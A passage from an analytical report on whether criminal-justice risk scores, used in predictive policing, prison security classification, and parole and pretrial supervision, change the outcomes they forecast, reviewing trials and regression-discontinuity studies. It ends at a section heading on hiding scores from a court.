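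In the Southwest division, Mohler and colleagues also scored the algorithm on days when officers did not have its map, which comes close to directly measuring how a forecast affects its own accuracy. The algorithm's squares contained 4.7 per cent of the division's target crimes on those days and 3.9 per cent on days when officers had the map. Deterrence would produce such a fall, making the forecast slightly self-defeating. But the counts were only 46 and 38 crimes, and Mohler and colleagues give no significance test for the difference. A 95 per cent interval for it runs from a fall of about 2.6 percentage points to a rise of about 1 point, so the trial cannot establish whether giving officers the map lowered or raised the forecast's accuracy.

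Their main result is that patrols using the algorithm reduced crime by 7.4 per cent. This figure comes from a regression of daily crime on the minutes officers spent in the squares, and those minutes were not randomly assigned. Officers patrolled when they weren't answering calls, so they probably had less time to patrol on days with more crime. That alone would make patrol time appear to reduce crime.

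Because the trial assigned maps to days at random, the crime totals can be compared directly. Foothill division had 346 target crimes on its 62 algorithm days and 347 on its 62 analyst days. Southwest had 981 on its 117 algorithm days and 986 on its 117 analyst days. The choice of map therefore made little visible difference to the total. This does not show that patrols fail to deter crime, since officers received a map on both kinds of day. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, accept that the trial was too imprecise to show that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did.

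Their paper compares arrests in the same trial. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Total arrests in each division did not rise on algorithm days either. Inside the chosen squares, however, there were about twice as many arrests when the algorithm had picked them. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the higher crime in those squares, and arrests per reported crime support them:

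| Division | Analyst's squares | Algorithm's squares |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 10.3% | 10.7% |

The comparison can show whether the algorithm changed the racial mix of arrests relative to the analysts, who often worked from recent crime maps themselves. It could not detect any bias that both methods shared, as Brantingham and colleagues recognise. The algorithm did not use arrest data, so the doubling of arrests could not feed back into its map. If a system did use arrest data, researchers would need to know whether the extra arrests were due to crime levels there or to the patrols themselves. They could test this by comparing arrests in the algorithm's squares on days when officers had its map with arrests on days when they did not.

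The trial was also a poor test of a feedback loop that builds over time. It switched at random between algorithm days and analyst days, and both fed the same crime records, so the software never trained on records shaped only by its own patrols. On average, 62 per cent of the algorithm's squares were still on the map thirty days later, which could reflect either stable crime or feedback. Mohler and colleagues suggest adding patrol times and locations to future models to account for the effect of patrols on crime.

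The police in Shreveport, Louisiana, used a model with an input more likely to create a loop. RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014) says the force used seven factors, including juvenile arrests over the previous six months, to forecast property crime in squares 400 feet across. Officers in one of the commands using the forecasts looked for truants and drug offences in the flagged squares. If they arrested more juveniles there, the next forecasts for those squares could rise without any increase in property crime.

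The evaluation did not test for feedback. It compared property crime in three districts that used the forecasts with three that did not, over seven months in 2012, and found no significant difference. The trial was likely to detect only a fall in crime of about 30 per cent or more. Officers' overtime also dropped from 1,149 hours in June to 410 in September. The flagged squares changed little from month to month, and officers said they already knew where the hot spots were. As in Los Angeles, either feedback or persistent crime could explain that stability, and seven months is a short trial for a model that uses data from the previous six months.

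### The direction depends on the crime

Jabri's study of a large American jurisdiction comes closer to measuring the slope of the reaction function, which is how much recorded crime changes when a place is added to the map. In November 2019 the jurisdiction added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes in its PredPol forecasts, which changed the squares officers received. The software kept calculating squares under the old settings, but officers no longer saw them. Jabri could therefore compare these unseen squares with the ones officers had received before the change.

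Sending officers to a square reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 offences per 1,000 squares. Jabri found no evidence that the crime moved to surrounding squares. Recorded traffic incidents, which officers mostly create by stopping drivers, appeared to rise, though the evidence was weaker. Jabri also found evidence that the patrols widened the gap between Black and white people in arrests for traffic incidents and for serious violent crime. For violent crime, the gap widened because arrests of white people fell.

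The same patrol can make one forecast self-defeating and another self-fulfilling. After officers patrolled a square, a map trained on burglaries would tend to lower the square's rank, while a map trained on traffic stops would raise it. An agency can influence which loop it gets by choosing what to predict, without correcting the algorithm.

Akpinar and colleagues describe a trial in Pittsburgh that also suggests patrols need not generate many records. Officers patrolled predicted hot spots about 20,000 times and made only four arrests. Serious violent crime fell by 34 per cent in the temporary hot spots and 24 per cent in the long-standing ones. Simulations often leave out deterrence. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which models Baltimore, lists this omission among its limitations, as well as its use of a single reporting rate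 for every neighbourhood.

### Differences in who reports crime

If a map forecasts only the crimes that the public reports, patrols no longer add directly to its records, but the public does not report every crime. In the United States in 2018, victims reported 63 per cent of robberies, 38 per cent of simple assaults and 25 per cent of rapes and sexual assaults to the police, according to survey figures that Akpinar and colleagues cite. A map trained on reports will underestimate crime wherever people are less likely to report it.

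Akpinar and colleagues measured the effects of uneven crime reporting in a simulation based on Bogotá, Colombia, where the chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 people on whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. Unusually, the results are available for each of the city's 19 urban districts. The researchers simulated crimes to match these districts, removed the unreported ones, and trained a model like PredPol's on the rest. The simulation favored the model, because the crimes followed the same kind of formula that the model used. Even so, the predicted hot spots shifted away from districts with high crime and low reporting, towards districts with more reporting and, in some cases, less crime.

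The error can persist without growing. Suppose two districts each have 100 robberies a month, and victims report 60 in the first and 30 in the second. The map shows twice as much crime in the first district, and retraining does not change this because the new data contain the same difference in reporting. Deterrence could make the outcome worse. If patrols reduce robberies and the force keeps moving patrols to wherever reports are highest, it will stop when reports are equal, which happens when the second district has twice as many actual robberies as the first.

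It is hard to guess which places have crimes missing from police records. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study in which victims reported 44 per cent of assaults by Black offenders on Black victims, a higher share than for any other racial pairing. Research has not found consistently lower reporting in poorer neighbourhoods. The police also decide which complaints to record. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* gives the example of Kensington, where officers tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents.

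A police force could estimate how much crime occurs in each district by dividing the district's reports by its reporting rate, if it knew that rate. The American victim survey publishes rates only for the whole country and for urban, suburban and rural areas, which is too coarse to correct a map of one city. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a more limited check that compares each area's reporting profile with those of similar areas. An auditor can use unusual profiles to decide where to look, but not to estimate how much crime is missing from the reports.

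### What European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any loop that remains. The Act lets developers choose the method, so they might filter the inputs, as Ensign and colleagues propose, or choose a prediction target that patrols do not inflate. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for high-risk uses such as policing.

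Article 5 already bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It exempts tools that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. A list like Chicago's could fall under the ban if police relied on the scores alone.

Crime maps may fall outside both rules. The ban covers predictions about individuals, and the Act's list of high-risk police uses also refers to assessments of people, such as their risk of offending. Software that only ranks streets does not clearly fit either description. The words "continue to learn" also exclude tools with fixed weights, such as the Public Safety Assessment, even though they can contribute to a feedback loop.

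## Prison security levels assigned by score

A prison security score affects where someone lives for months or years. When a person enters a US federal prison, staff add up points to predict how likely that person is to break prison rules, and people with more points go to stricter prisons. Researchers have also followed people after release to find out whether stricter placement changes how often they are arrested or imprisoned again.

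### From points to a prison

Chen and Shapiro (2006), in *Does Prison Harden Inmates?*, describe the form that federal prisons used in the 1980s.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Severity of any charge still pending | 0 to 7 |
| Severity of the current offence | 0 to 7 |
| Expected time in prison | 0 to 5 |
| Most serious offence behind an earlier prison term | 0 to 3 |
| Escapes and attempted escapes | 0 to 7 |
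| Past violence | 0 to 7 |
| Release before trial and voluntary surrender | −6 to 0 |

A total of 0 to 6 points meant minimum security, 7 to 9 meant low, 10 to 13 meant low/medium, and anything higher meant medium or high.

Because of the last item, a judge's decision before trial could affect a person's security level years later. Suppose two men each have seven points from the other six items. A judge released one of them without bail, and he later turned himself in to serve his sentence, so he loses six points and goes to minimum security. The other waited for trial in jail, so he keeps all seven points and goes to low security.

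The cut-offs suit a regression discontinuity design because a single point could depend on whether someone expected to serve 12 months or 13. Staff had no discretion over the points, so they could not easily move anyone across a cut-off.

The prisons differed a good deal. In a 1991 survey of federal prisoners, 14 per cent of those in minimum security had been allowed temporary leave, compared with 2.5 per cent in low security. One per cent of those in minimum security had been found guilty of assaulting another prisoner, compared with 3 per cent in low security.

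### Rearrests on either side of the cut-off

Chen and Shapiro studied 948 people released from federal prisons in the first half of 1987, using FBI records of their arrests over the next three years. They concentrated on the cut-off between six and seven points, where they had the most data.

Prisons barred some people, including those facing deportation, from minimum security whatever their score. About half of the people with six points were in minimum security, compared with 3 per cent of those with seven. Crossing the cut-off from six to seven points therefore raised the security level of about 45 people in every 100.

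*The impacts of incarceration on crime* (Roodman, 2017), a review of this research for a funder of criminal justice reform, reproduces the rearrest rates from the study's published version. The first figure in each cell is for people below the cut-off and the second is for people above it.

| Scores compared | People | Rearrested within one year | Within two years | Within three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
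| 6 and 7 | 44 and 32 | 23% and 34% | 41% and 56% | 52% and 63% |
| 5–6 and 7–8 | 91 and 52 | 20% and 35% | 36% and 56% | 48% and 63% |
| 4–6 and 7–9 | 170 and 85 | 22% and 32% | 35% and 48% | 46% and 58% |

Rearrests are more common above the cut-off in every comparison, but the comparison closest to the cut-off involves very few people. At one year, 11 of the 32 people just above the cut-off had been rearrested, compared with 10 of the 44 just below it. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from a rate about 9 percentage points lower above the cut-off to one about 32 points higher. The wider bands contain more people, but those people differ more in their scores and so perhaps in their initial risk.

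Chen and Shapiro used the whole sample by fitting a smooth curve relating scores to rearrest and measuring the jump at the cut-off. The second column of estimates adjusts for age, sex, race, education, marriage, employment and earlier convictions. Standard errors are in brackets, and an estimate generally needs to be about twice its standard error to be statistically significant.

| Time since release | Rise in rearrests at the cut-off, in percentage points | With adjustment |
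|---|---|---|
| One year | 18 (10) | 14 (9) |
| Two years | 25 (11) | 20 (11) |
| Three years | 20 (12) | 12 (12) |

They also analysed how soon people were rearrested. Crossing the cut-off roughly doubled the rate of rearrest, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.05 to 3.9 times. After adjustment the ratio fell to about 1.5, with an interval from 0.8 to 3.0.

The adjustment matters because people just above the cut-off seem to have been somewhat riskier. They were less likely to be married, to have had a job or to have finished high school, and more likely to have an earlier conviction. Chen and Shapiro stress that only the difference in marriage came close to statistical significance. But all four differences would predict more rearrests, which makes them more worrying together than any one alone.

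As a check, they looked at 211 people in prison medical facilities, who also had scores but lived apart from other prisoners whatever their score. If some hidden difference between people with six and seven points caused the jump in rearrests, the jump should have appeared in this group too. Instead, the estimates were falls of 4, 16 and 5 percentage points at one, two and three years. However, only 36 people in this group had six or seven points, and the standard errors were 12, 18 and 20 percentage points. A true rise of 20 percentage points at three years would be compatible with that result.

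The rise could also reflect more detection, since parole officers might watch people from stricter prisons more closely. Chen and Shapiro knew of no federal policy that tied supervision to a person's former security level, and the rise remained when they left out parole violations.

The 2006 draft of *Do Harsher Prison Conditions Reduce Recidivism?* concluded that harsher conditions lead to significantly more crime after release. The published version (2007) makes a weaker claim, that people in higher security were no less likely to reoffend and that "if anything" harsher conditions led to more crime. The numbers support the published wording better. Roodman thinks the finding is more likely right than wrong.

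### The California experiment

California prisons have four security levels, from Level I (minimum) to Level IV (maximum). Between November 1998 and April 1999, the state tested a new scoring system by applying it to new prisoners with odd identification numbers, while staff scored those with even numbers under the old system. The two systems usually assigned the same level, but 561 people qualified for Level I under the old system and Level III under the new one. Their identification numbers determined where they went, with 297 going to Level I and 264 to Level III.

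Conditions differed greatly between Level I and Level III prisons. *The Effect of Facility Security Classification on Serious Rules Violation Reports* (Tahamont, 2019) describes Level I prisons as open dormitories, often behind an unguarded chain-link fence. In Level III, most people live in cells inside a perimeter with armed guards.

In 2005, Camp and Gaes reported the results for misconduct. According to Tahamont's summary, about 60 per cent of the group broke a rule within two years, whichever level they were in. Serious misconduct was no more common in Level I. With groups of this size, a finding of no difference has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect but not a large one.

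In *Unintended Consequences*, however, Gaes and Camp (2009) found that after release, people placed in Level III were more likely to return to prison than those placed in Level I. Roodman reports that their rate of return was 31 per cent higher, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. If 40 of every 100 people from Level I went back within some period, this would imply about 49 of every 100 from Level III.

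Gaes and Camp contrast an intended consequence of strict placement, control of serious misconduct, with an unintended one, more returns to prison. But the misconduct figures for these 561 people show little sign that strict placement had the intended effect.

Random placement should have made this stronger evidence than the federal study, but the two groups also served different amounts of time. People in Level III spent an average of 16.3 months in prison and people in Level I spent 23.0, so the Level III group was about a year younger at release. Roodman suggests that this could have happened by chance, or that a parole board might have treated tougher conditions as a substitute for a longer stay. Either way, the experiment cannot separate the effect of Level III's harsher conditions from the effect of a shorter stay.

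An older California experiment that Roodman reviews suggests which way this could bias the result. In 1970 the state randomly chose about half of 1,310 men for release six months early. Within two years, courts had sent 11.2 per cent of the early group back to prison for new convictions, against 8.0 per cent of the others (*p* = 0.06). If a shorter stay by itself raises returns to prison, some of the 31 per cent may be due to time served rather than security level. Roodman gives Gaes and Camp's result less weight than Chen and Shapiro's for this reason.

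### When strict placement changes misconduct

Other studies found that strict placement does change misconduct, though they disagree about the direction. Tahamont used records of about 60,000 men in California prisons in 2008–09 and compared those on either side of the cut-offs. Men placed in Level III were about 11 percentage points (standard error 4) less likely to receive a serious rules violation report than similar men placed in Level II. She found no effect at the cut-off between Levels III and IV. In an earlier cut-off study of 3,000 California prisoners, Berk and de Leeuw (1999) found that Level IV reduced misconduct.

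The reduction in Level III was almost entirely in the least serious reports, such as those for gambling, bartering and refusing to work. Dormitories may give people more chances to break minor rules and fewer places to hide it. Tahamont also suggests that behaviour may have been the same, but that officers in Level III let minor violations pass because they were more worried about their own safety.

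Gwinn, Harer and Langan (2025), in *Effects of Prison Security Level on the Violent Misconduct*, found the opposite among people in federal prison for the first time. Violent misconduct was higher just above the cut-offs for medium and high security than just below them. They call this an "inflator effect". It makes the score self-fulfilling, because placement at a higher security level increases the violent misconduct that the score is meant to predict.

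Such violence could also raise a person's later scores. Chen and Shapiro describe a form that counted an assault towards past violence even if only a prison disciplinary committee had recorded it. A man who got into a fight in a stricter prison could therefore start his next sentence with more points.

These misconduct results don't contradict the rise in rearrests or returns. They cover only behaviour in prison, and a prison can suppress gambling while still making people more likely to reoffend after release.

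### What a check on misconduct would miss

Federal prisons now use a separate tool, PATTERN, to predict reoffending, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Federal Prisoner Statistics Collected Under the First Step Act, 2025* (2026). An agency with two tools would normally check each against its own target. In the California experiment, an analyst who checked the security score against misconduct would have found the same 60 per cent rate in both levels. The analyst would have concluded that strict placement did no harm, because the extra returns to prison happened later and went into different records.

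Checking the reoffending tool would not necessarily reveal the problem either. Suppose its developers fit it to data on people released from strict prisons. Those people return to prison more often, partly because of the strict prisons, but they also tend to have long records and histories of violence, which is why they had high security scores. In the fitted tool, their histories would account for all the extra returns, and its predictions could still be well calibrated. Placements based on the security score would raise the return rates in the reoffending tool's data, but checking the accuracy of either tool would not show that the placements were a cause.

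Managers who judge prisons only by misconduct could also favour the more harmful one. Tahamont found fewer misconduct reports in Level III than in Level II. Lerman (2009) studied an earlier sample at the same cut-off and found that, among people with little criminal history, those just above it had more antisocial attitudes than those just below. Tahamont reports that Lerman also found that people assigned to the higher level had more friends in gangs and were more likely to join a gang in prison. Neither study followed people after release, so we can only guess that these gang ties lead to later crime.

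California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2019) criticised the state's score on related grounds. It found that prisons may be assigning unnecessary security to people who are prone to minor but not serious misconduct. This would require extra guards, and it might also make those people more likely to return to prison.

A cut-off study estimates what happens when one person moves to a different security level, and the effect of moving thousands could be quite different. Chen and Shapiro point out that the harm of higher security may come from other prisoners. If so, moving one man from low to minimum security might help him but expose the prisoners already there to worse company. The finding therefore doesn't show that prisons should move everyone to a lower level.

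Another reason for caution is that the evidence is old. The people in Chen and Shapiro's study left prison in 1987, and those in the California experiment entered it in 1998 and 1999. Federal officials have since refined their score, and California revised its own in 2003. But a prison system could repeat the comparison without changing anyone's placement, by linking its scores to later arrest records. Tahamont's data include 3,520 men within two points of the cut-off between Levels II and III, about 25 times as many as Chen and Shapiro had when they compared scores 5–6 with 7–8.

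## Parole and pretrial supervision set by score cut-offs

About three quarters of the people sent to American prisons leave before their sentence ends and serve the rest on parole, according to *Community Supervision & Public Safety* (Doleac and LaForest, 2022). A person on parole lives in the community, reports to an officer and must follow extra rules. Courts use similar supervision for people awaiting trial and for people on probation, a sentence served in the community instead of prison.

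Supervision is the cleanest setting for measuring how a risk score affects the outcome it predicts. Many agencies use a score to decide how closely to watch each person, and in some the score alone determines the level of supervision, so one extra point can change how often someone meets an officer and little else. The people supervised are also not in jail, which avoids most of the censoring of outcomes that jail causes.

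Closer supervision could improve or worsen the outcome, and a cut-off study measures the net effect. Someone who expects a visit may stay out of trouble, and an officer may find them a place in a treatment programme. But officers who visit more often also notice more violations, and frequent appointments can make people miss shifts at work.

### Breaking the law and breaking the rules

People under supervision can be sent to prison for a technical violation, without committing a crime. A technical violation is a breach of the supervision rules, such as missing an appointment, staying out after a curfew or failing a drug test. In Pennsylvania, 95 per cent of people on parole may not drink alcohol, so having a beer can go on a parolee's record when it would not be recorded for a neighbour who isn't under supervision. Doleac and LaForest note that agencies treat violations as warnings of future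 crime, but that it is unclear whether violations predict it.

Franco, Harding and colleagues (2025), in *Failing to Follow the Rules*, used Michigan's sentencing guidelines to study how prison affects later returns to prison. The guidelines score each person's criminal record, and crossing a cut-off in that score raised the chance of a prison sentence by 9.5 percentage points. Prison in Michigan normally leads to parole. Among people whose sentence depended on the cut-off, going to prison raised the chance of a later return for a technical violation by 26 percentage points within five years, but had no significant effect on returns for new crimes. An analyst who counted every return to prison as reoffending would conclude that the people with higher record scores turned out to be more dangerous.

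Taking people into custody for violations can also lower the number of recorded arrests. Franco and colleagues did not use arrests as an outcome, because parole officers sometimes take people into custody themselves, leaving the police with no arrest to record. A person sent back to prison for a missed appointment also can't be arrested in the community the following month. Offending could therefore rise under closer supervision even if the arrest rate stays flat. Any such increase is probably small, since Franco and colleagues cite research from Kansas in which only a tenth of violations involved new criminal behaviour.

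### Two cut-offs in Pennsylvania

Before a parole hearing in Pennsylvania, prisoners take a risk test called the Level of Service Inventory–Revised. Between 2005 and 2019, the score alone determined how often almost everyone on parole had to meet an officer. Low supervision meant one meeting every three months, medium one a month, and high one every two weeks. *Parole Supervision on the Margins* (LaForest-Tucker, 2024), a preliminary draft, compares people on either side of the two cut-offs between these levels, with 33,310 people around the lower cut-off and 48,685 around the upper one.

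For each cut-off, the table shows the change in the share of people who had each outcome within a year of release. The standard errors are about one percentage point.

| Outcome | Low to medium supervision | Medium to high supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Any recidivism | −2.6 points (−10%) | +2.0 points (+5%) |
| New arrest | −0.6 points (−4%) | +2.1 points (+9%) |
| Return to prison for a violation | −1.8 points (−9%) | +1.4 points (+4%) |
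| Minor violation | −1.1 points (−3%) | −1.1 points (−3%) |

These percentages imply that recidivism fell from about 26 to 23 per cent at the lower cut-off and rose from about 40 to 42 per cent at the upper one. The score was therefore self-defeating at the lower cut-off and self-fulfilling at the upper one. As with the AUC earlier, the benefit at the lower cut-off would make the test look slightly less accurate, and the harm at the upper one would make it look slightly more accurate.

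The evidence for harm at the upper cut-off is somewhat stronger than for benefit at the lower one. Parole interviewers see the test result, so a higher score might keep some people in prison and change who appears in the data. LaForest-Tucker therefore repeated the analysis using only people whom both the prison superintendent and the parole board's scoring instrument had recommended for release. In that group, the fall at the lower cut-off shrank to 1.7 points and was no longer statistically significant, while the rise in arrests at the upper cut-off grew to 2.5 points and became more clearly significant. However, he tested six outcomes at each cut-off, and only two of the twelve main results were significant at the usual 5 per cent level. If the outcomes were independent, chance would produce two or more such results about one time in eight.

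It is also unclear why arrests rose. LaForest-Tucker suggests that two meetings a month are too great a burden, but that explains missed appointments better than new arrests, and employment barely changed. Officers may instead have detected more offenses, but then they should also have recorded more minor violations, and those fell slightly.

LaForest-Tucker concludes overall that more supervision mostly brings more violations, with little effect on arrests. That pattern comes mainly from the special conditions of parole, such as curfews and bans on contact with certain people. The interviewers at the parole hearing choose these conditions, and some impose more than others. Because the schedule assigned interviewers to hearings more or less at random, he could estimate the effect of each additional condition. An additional condition raised returns to prison for technical violations by 1.6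 percentage points, or 10 per cent, and left arrests unchanged.

The test could have a larger effect through these conditions than through the number of meetings. If a high score led interviewers to add three conditions, returns to prison would rise by almost five points with no extra arrests. LaForest-Tucker did not measure how much the score influences the choice of conditions.

Violations also depended on the parole officer. Parole offices assigned people to officers according to caseload, so chance largely decided who got which officer. The officer had no visible effect on arrests but did affect minor violations and recorded employment. LaForest-Tucker could not tell whether some officers changed how people behaved or simply wrote more down, so a model trained to predict minor violations might partly be predicting officers' record-keeping.

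### Court dates under pretrial supervision

*Assessing the Effectiveness of Varying Intensities of Pretrial Supervision* (Valentine and Picard, 2023), a similar study for the research organisation MDRC, used cases from 2017 to 2019 in a large city (Site 1) and a rural county (Site 2) in the western United States. A grid combined each defendant's score, from 0 to 82, with the type of charge to recommend a level of supervision. Low supervision meant reminders and a check-in after each hearing. Medium supervision added a monthly meeting, and high supervision required three meetings a month.

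The figures below are for released defendants at each cut-off. The first number in each pair is for the less intensive level.

| Levels compared | Site | Attended every hearing | No new arrest within six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None and low | 1 | 67.3% and 66.2% | 80.8% and 83.0% |
| Low and medium | Both | 65.5% and 65.5% | 67.3% and 67.9% |
| Medium and high | 2 | 59.2% and 61.5% | 47.6% and 52.1% |

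None of the differences is statistically significant, and Valentine and Picard conclude that lighter supervision worked as well as heavier supervision. (MDRC's *Rethinking Pretrial Release*, a short summary, prints the 67.3 and 66.2 per cent the other way round, which does not affect the conclusion.)

The middle comparison supports that conclusion best because it pools both sites. The other two are weaker. At Site 1, judges could ignore the grid, and 59 per cent of people recommended for no supervision got some anyway. A recommendation of low supervision raised that share to 87 per cent, so it changed whether someone was supervised in only about 28 cases in 100. The table would therefore show any effect of supervision at roughly a quarter of its real size. At Site 2, staff followed the grid closely, but the sample was small. The published *p*-value implies a 95 per cent interval for attendance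 from about 6 points lower under high supervision to about 10 points higher.

The cut-offs had a much clearer effect on who was released from jail. Judges at both sites saw the score and the recommendation before deciding on release. At Site 2, crossing from medium to high lowered the share released from 71 to 57 per cent. At the two sites combined, crossing from low to medium lowered it from 87 to 79 per cent. In Valentine and Picard's example grid, the cut-offs are also the boundaries between risk categories, so judges may have been reacting to the category rather than the recommended supervision.

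These figures directly measure how much more likely detention becomes when the same person gets a higher score, which the totals from Kentucky and Travis County could not show. The rough estimate of 0.03 for the slope of the reaction function was based on a 4-point change in detention. If the change is instead 8 to 14 points and the other inputs stay the same, the slope would be about 0.06 to 0.11.

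The same figures contain a real case of censoring. Among all defendants at the upper cut-off in Site 2, including those in jail, 78 per cent of the high group and 68 per cent of the medium group had missed no hearing. The difference is statistically significant, but it arose mostly because the high group had more people in jail. Most of the gap disappears among released defendants, so including those in jail could make high supervision look more effective than it was.

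### Ankle monitors and detection

MDRC also studied electronic monitoring, in which a person wears a device that reports their location. Monitored defendants attended court about as often as similar unmonitored defendants, but had more new arrests. MDRC attributes the additional arrests to a "supervision effect", which would be a detection effect, because constant location data make it easier for officers to notice an infraction.

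The explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it. MDRC matched defendants on recorded characteristics, so it could not account for unrecorded factors that led judges to order monitors. Location data also make a breached curfew easier to detect than a theft.

A cut-off study would have been more convincing, and Valentine and Picard tried one at Site 1. The grid recommended monitors above a certain score, but judges largely ignored it. They ordered monitors for 14 per cent of released defendants just below the cut-off and 19 per cent just above it. That difference was too small for the study to detect an effect of realistic size.

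### Trials of lighter and heavier supervision

Studies from other places have mostly also found that the intensity of supervision has little effect on new crime. Georgiou (2014), in *Does increased post-release supervision of criminal offenders reduce recidivism?*, used a large sample from Washington State, where a risk score also set the level of supervision after release. At both cut-offs he studied, people who received more supervision were no less likely to reoffend.

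Philadelphia's probation department ran a randomised trial before changing its policy. A forecasting model identified 1,559 people at low risk of serious crime, and the researchers randomly assigned half of them to lighter supervision. According to *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data* (2021), officers in that group had about 400 people each instead of about 150. People under lighter supervision averaged 2.4 office visits a year, compared with 4.5 under standard supervision. Over the following year, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many people were arrested, how often, how soon or for how serious an offence. The department then moved people to lighter supervision if the model forecast that they would not be arrested.

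The trial tested a difference of only about two visits a year, among people who rarely offend, so it can't show what would happen if the department stopped supervising them. But it tested the decision the department was about to make. Fewer visits didn't noticeably change the outcome, which is some evidence that the new policy would not undermine the forecasts behind it.

Doleac and LaForest describe a trial at several American sites in which intensive supervision had no effect on new arrests but sent more people to prison for technical violations. In a Los Angeles trial, intensive probation led to notably worse outcomes for low-risk children under 15. If a score had wrongly put such a child in a high-risk category, the intensive probation that followed could have helped make the score accurate.

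### Evidence that supervision reduces crime

Two studies found that supervision reduces offending. In July 2018 Minnesota began choosing people for intensive supervision by risk alone, instead of mostly by their offence. *The Effects of Intensive Post-Release Correctional Supervision on Recidivism* (2021) followed 1,818 people released that year. Intensive supervision reduced general, felony and violent reoffending, but increased returns to prison for technical violations. Part of the reduction may be because people could not reoffend in the community while they were back in prison.

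In *From Custody to Community*, a study of England and Wales, Gehrsitz, Grant and McIntyre (2026) deal with this problem better. They used a law that introduced a year of supervision after prison sentences of under 12 months. It applied only to offences committed on or after 1 February 2015, so they compared people who had offended just before and just after that date. In the first four weeks after release, supervision cut reoffending by 15 per cent. Part of that fall came from probation officers sending people back to prison, usually for 14 days. But reoffending was still 5.5 per cent lower after three years, long after supervision had ended, and such short stays in prison can't explain that.

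This is strong evidence that supervision can change behaviour, because recorded offences fell during the supervised year even though detection should have pushed them up. However, the study compares supervision with no supervision, while most of the American studies compare more supervision with less. Perhaps some contact with an officer helps but further meetings add nothing, which would fit the fall at Pennsylvania's lower cut-off. It would fit the first row of the MDRC table less well, although the comparison there was heavily diluted.

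The study bears on whether agencies should concentrate supervision on people with high scores, although it does not measure the effect of a score, because the law assigned supervision by date. The lasting benefit was largest for people in prison for the first time. People with several earlier prison terms, whom risk scores usually rate higher, reoffended less only in the short run. If this English pattern holds elsewhere, supervision by score gives the most attention to the people it changes least, and their scores would stay accurate because the supervision failed. However, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Pretrial Monitoring Research Summary* (2025) finds that monitoring shows more promise for people with the worst prospects.

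### Officers who override the score

Parole officers in Georgia receive a score from 1 to 10 and a recommended level of supervision for each person they supervise, but may choose a different level. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores were next to a cut-off. Officers departed from the recommendation in about a quarter of these cases. When they chose stricter supervision than recommended, the share of people with a new arrest within three years was 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower than for similar people whose officers followed the recommendation. When they chose lighter supervision, there was no significant difference.

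Taken at face value, this is a larger benefit from supervision than any cut-off study has found, but officers chose whom to override. Assamidanov and Powell argue that their estimate therefore understates the benefit, because officers would be stricter with people they thought more likely to reoffend. Powell works for the Georgia agency.

Another possibility is that officers may have been worried about how serious a new offence would be rather than how likely it was. In Assamidanov and Powell's data, the people whom officers moved to stricter supervision were older than those whose officers followed the score, and had more arrests for violence but fewer for drugs and property crime. Such people could well have had fewer new arrests of any kind under either level of supervision. Assamidanov and Powell adjust for many of these differences, and their estimate is smallest in the version with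 the most adjustments. That version also adjusts for events during supervision, some of which the stricter level may itself have caused.

The study is more informative about how the feedback loop works. Georgia's score uses earlier revocations, which are decisions to end someone's parole or probation and often send them to prison, as one of its inputs. A man could miss appointments under strict supervision, lose his parole, and have a higher score at his next release without having committed another crime. Unlike the formula, an officer who knows that a revocation was for missed appointments can discount it, and officers seem to have offset the feedback to some extent. People they moved to lighter supervision had an average of 0.14 earlier parole revocations, compared with 0.08 for people whose officers followed the score.

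### How far categories and overrides limited the effect

When scores are divided into a few levels, most changes in a score do not affect a person's supervision, but a single point can change it at a cut-off. In Pennsylvania, a person just above the lower cut-off could gain several points and still have one meeting a month. The state also moved its cut-offs twice, so a score of 27 led to one meeting a month in 2008, two in 2010 and one again in 2016, although the forecast had not changed.

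The jumps in Pennsylvania were small and in opposite directions. If they were the same for everyone, moving a person from just below the lower cut-off to just above the upper one would lower their risk of recidivism by 2.6 points at the first cut-off and raise it by 2.0 at the second. Actual recidivism rises by about 16 points over that range, so the average slope of the reaction function would be about −0.04. An auditor who saw only this average would not learn that supervision was helping at one cut-off and possibly doing harm at the other. The downward jump at the lower cut-off can also leave some people with no correct forecast.

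Coarse categories kept the effect small only because the supervision levels on either side of each cut-off differed by a meeting or two a month. The pretrial cut-offs were just as coarse, but crossing one lowered the chance of release by up to 14 percentage points. An agency that wanted to limit a score's influence would therefore need to consider what changes at each cut-off as well as how many cut-offs there are.

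Overrides limited the score's influence on treatment. At Site 1, the recommendation determined whether someone was supervised in about 28 cases in 100, while at Site 2, where staff applied the grid, it determined whether supervision was medium or high in more than 80. But outcomes hardly differed at Site 2 either, so the overrides at Site 1 can't explain the lack of harm there. Many of those overrides also made supervision stricter. Of the people recommended for no supervision, 28 per cent got more than the low level, which subjected them to additional rules.

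Neither safeguard stops violations from feeding into later scores. An agency could prevent this by leaving revocations for rule-breaking out of the formula and checking its forecasts against new convictions instead of returns to prison. Supervision would still affect convictions if it changed behaviour or helped police catch people, but a missed appointment would no longer count as evidence that the forecast was right.

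## Measuring what would happen without the score

A cut-off study shows how a score affects people close to a threshold, but it reveals little about everyone else and can't show what would happen if an agency stopped using the score. The agency can find that out by hiding the score in randomly chosen cases and comparing their outcomes with the rest. Analysts who have only old records can try to estimate what would have happened to each person under one particular decision, such as release without bail.

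### A court that hid the score in half its cases

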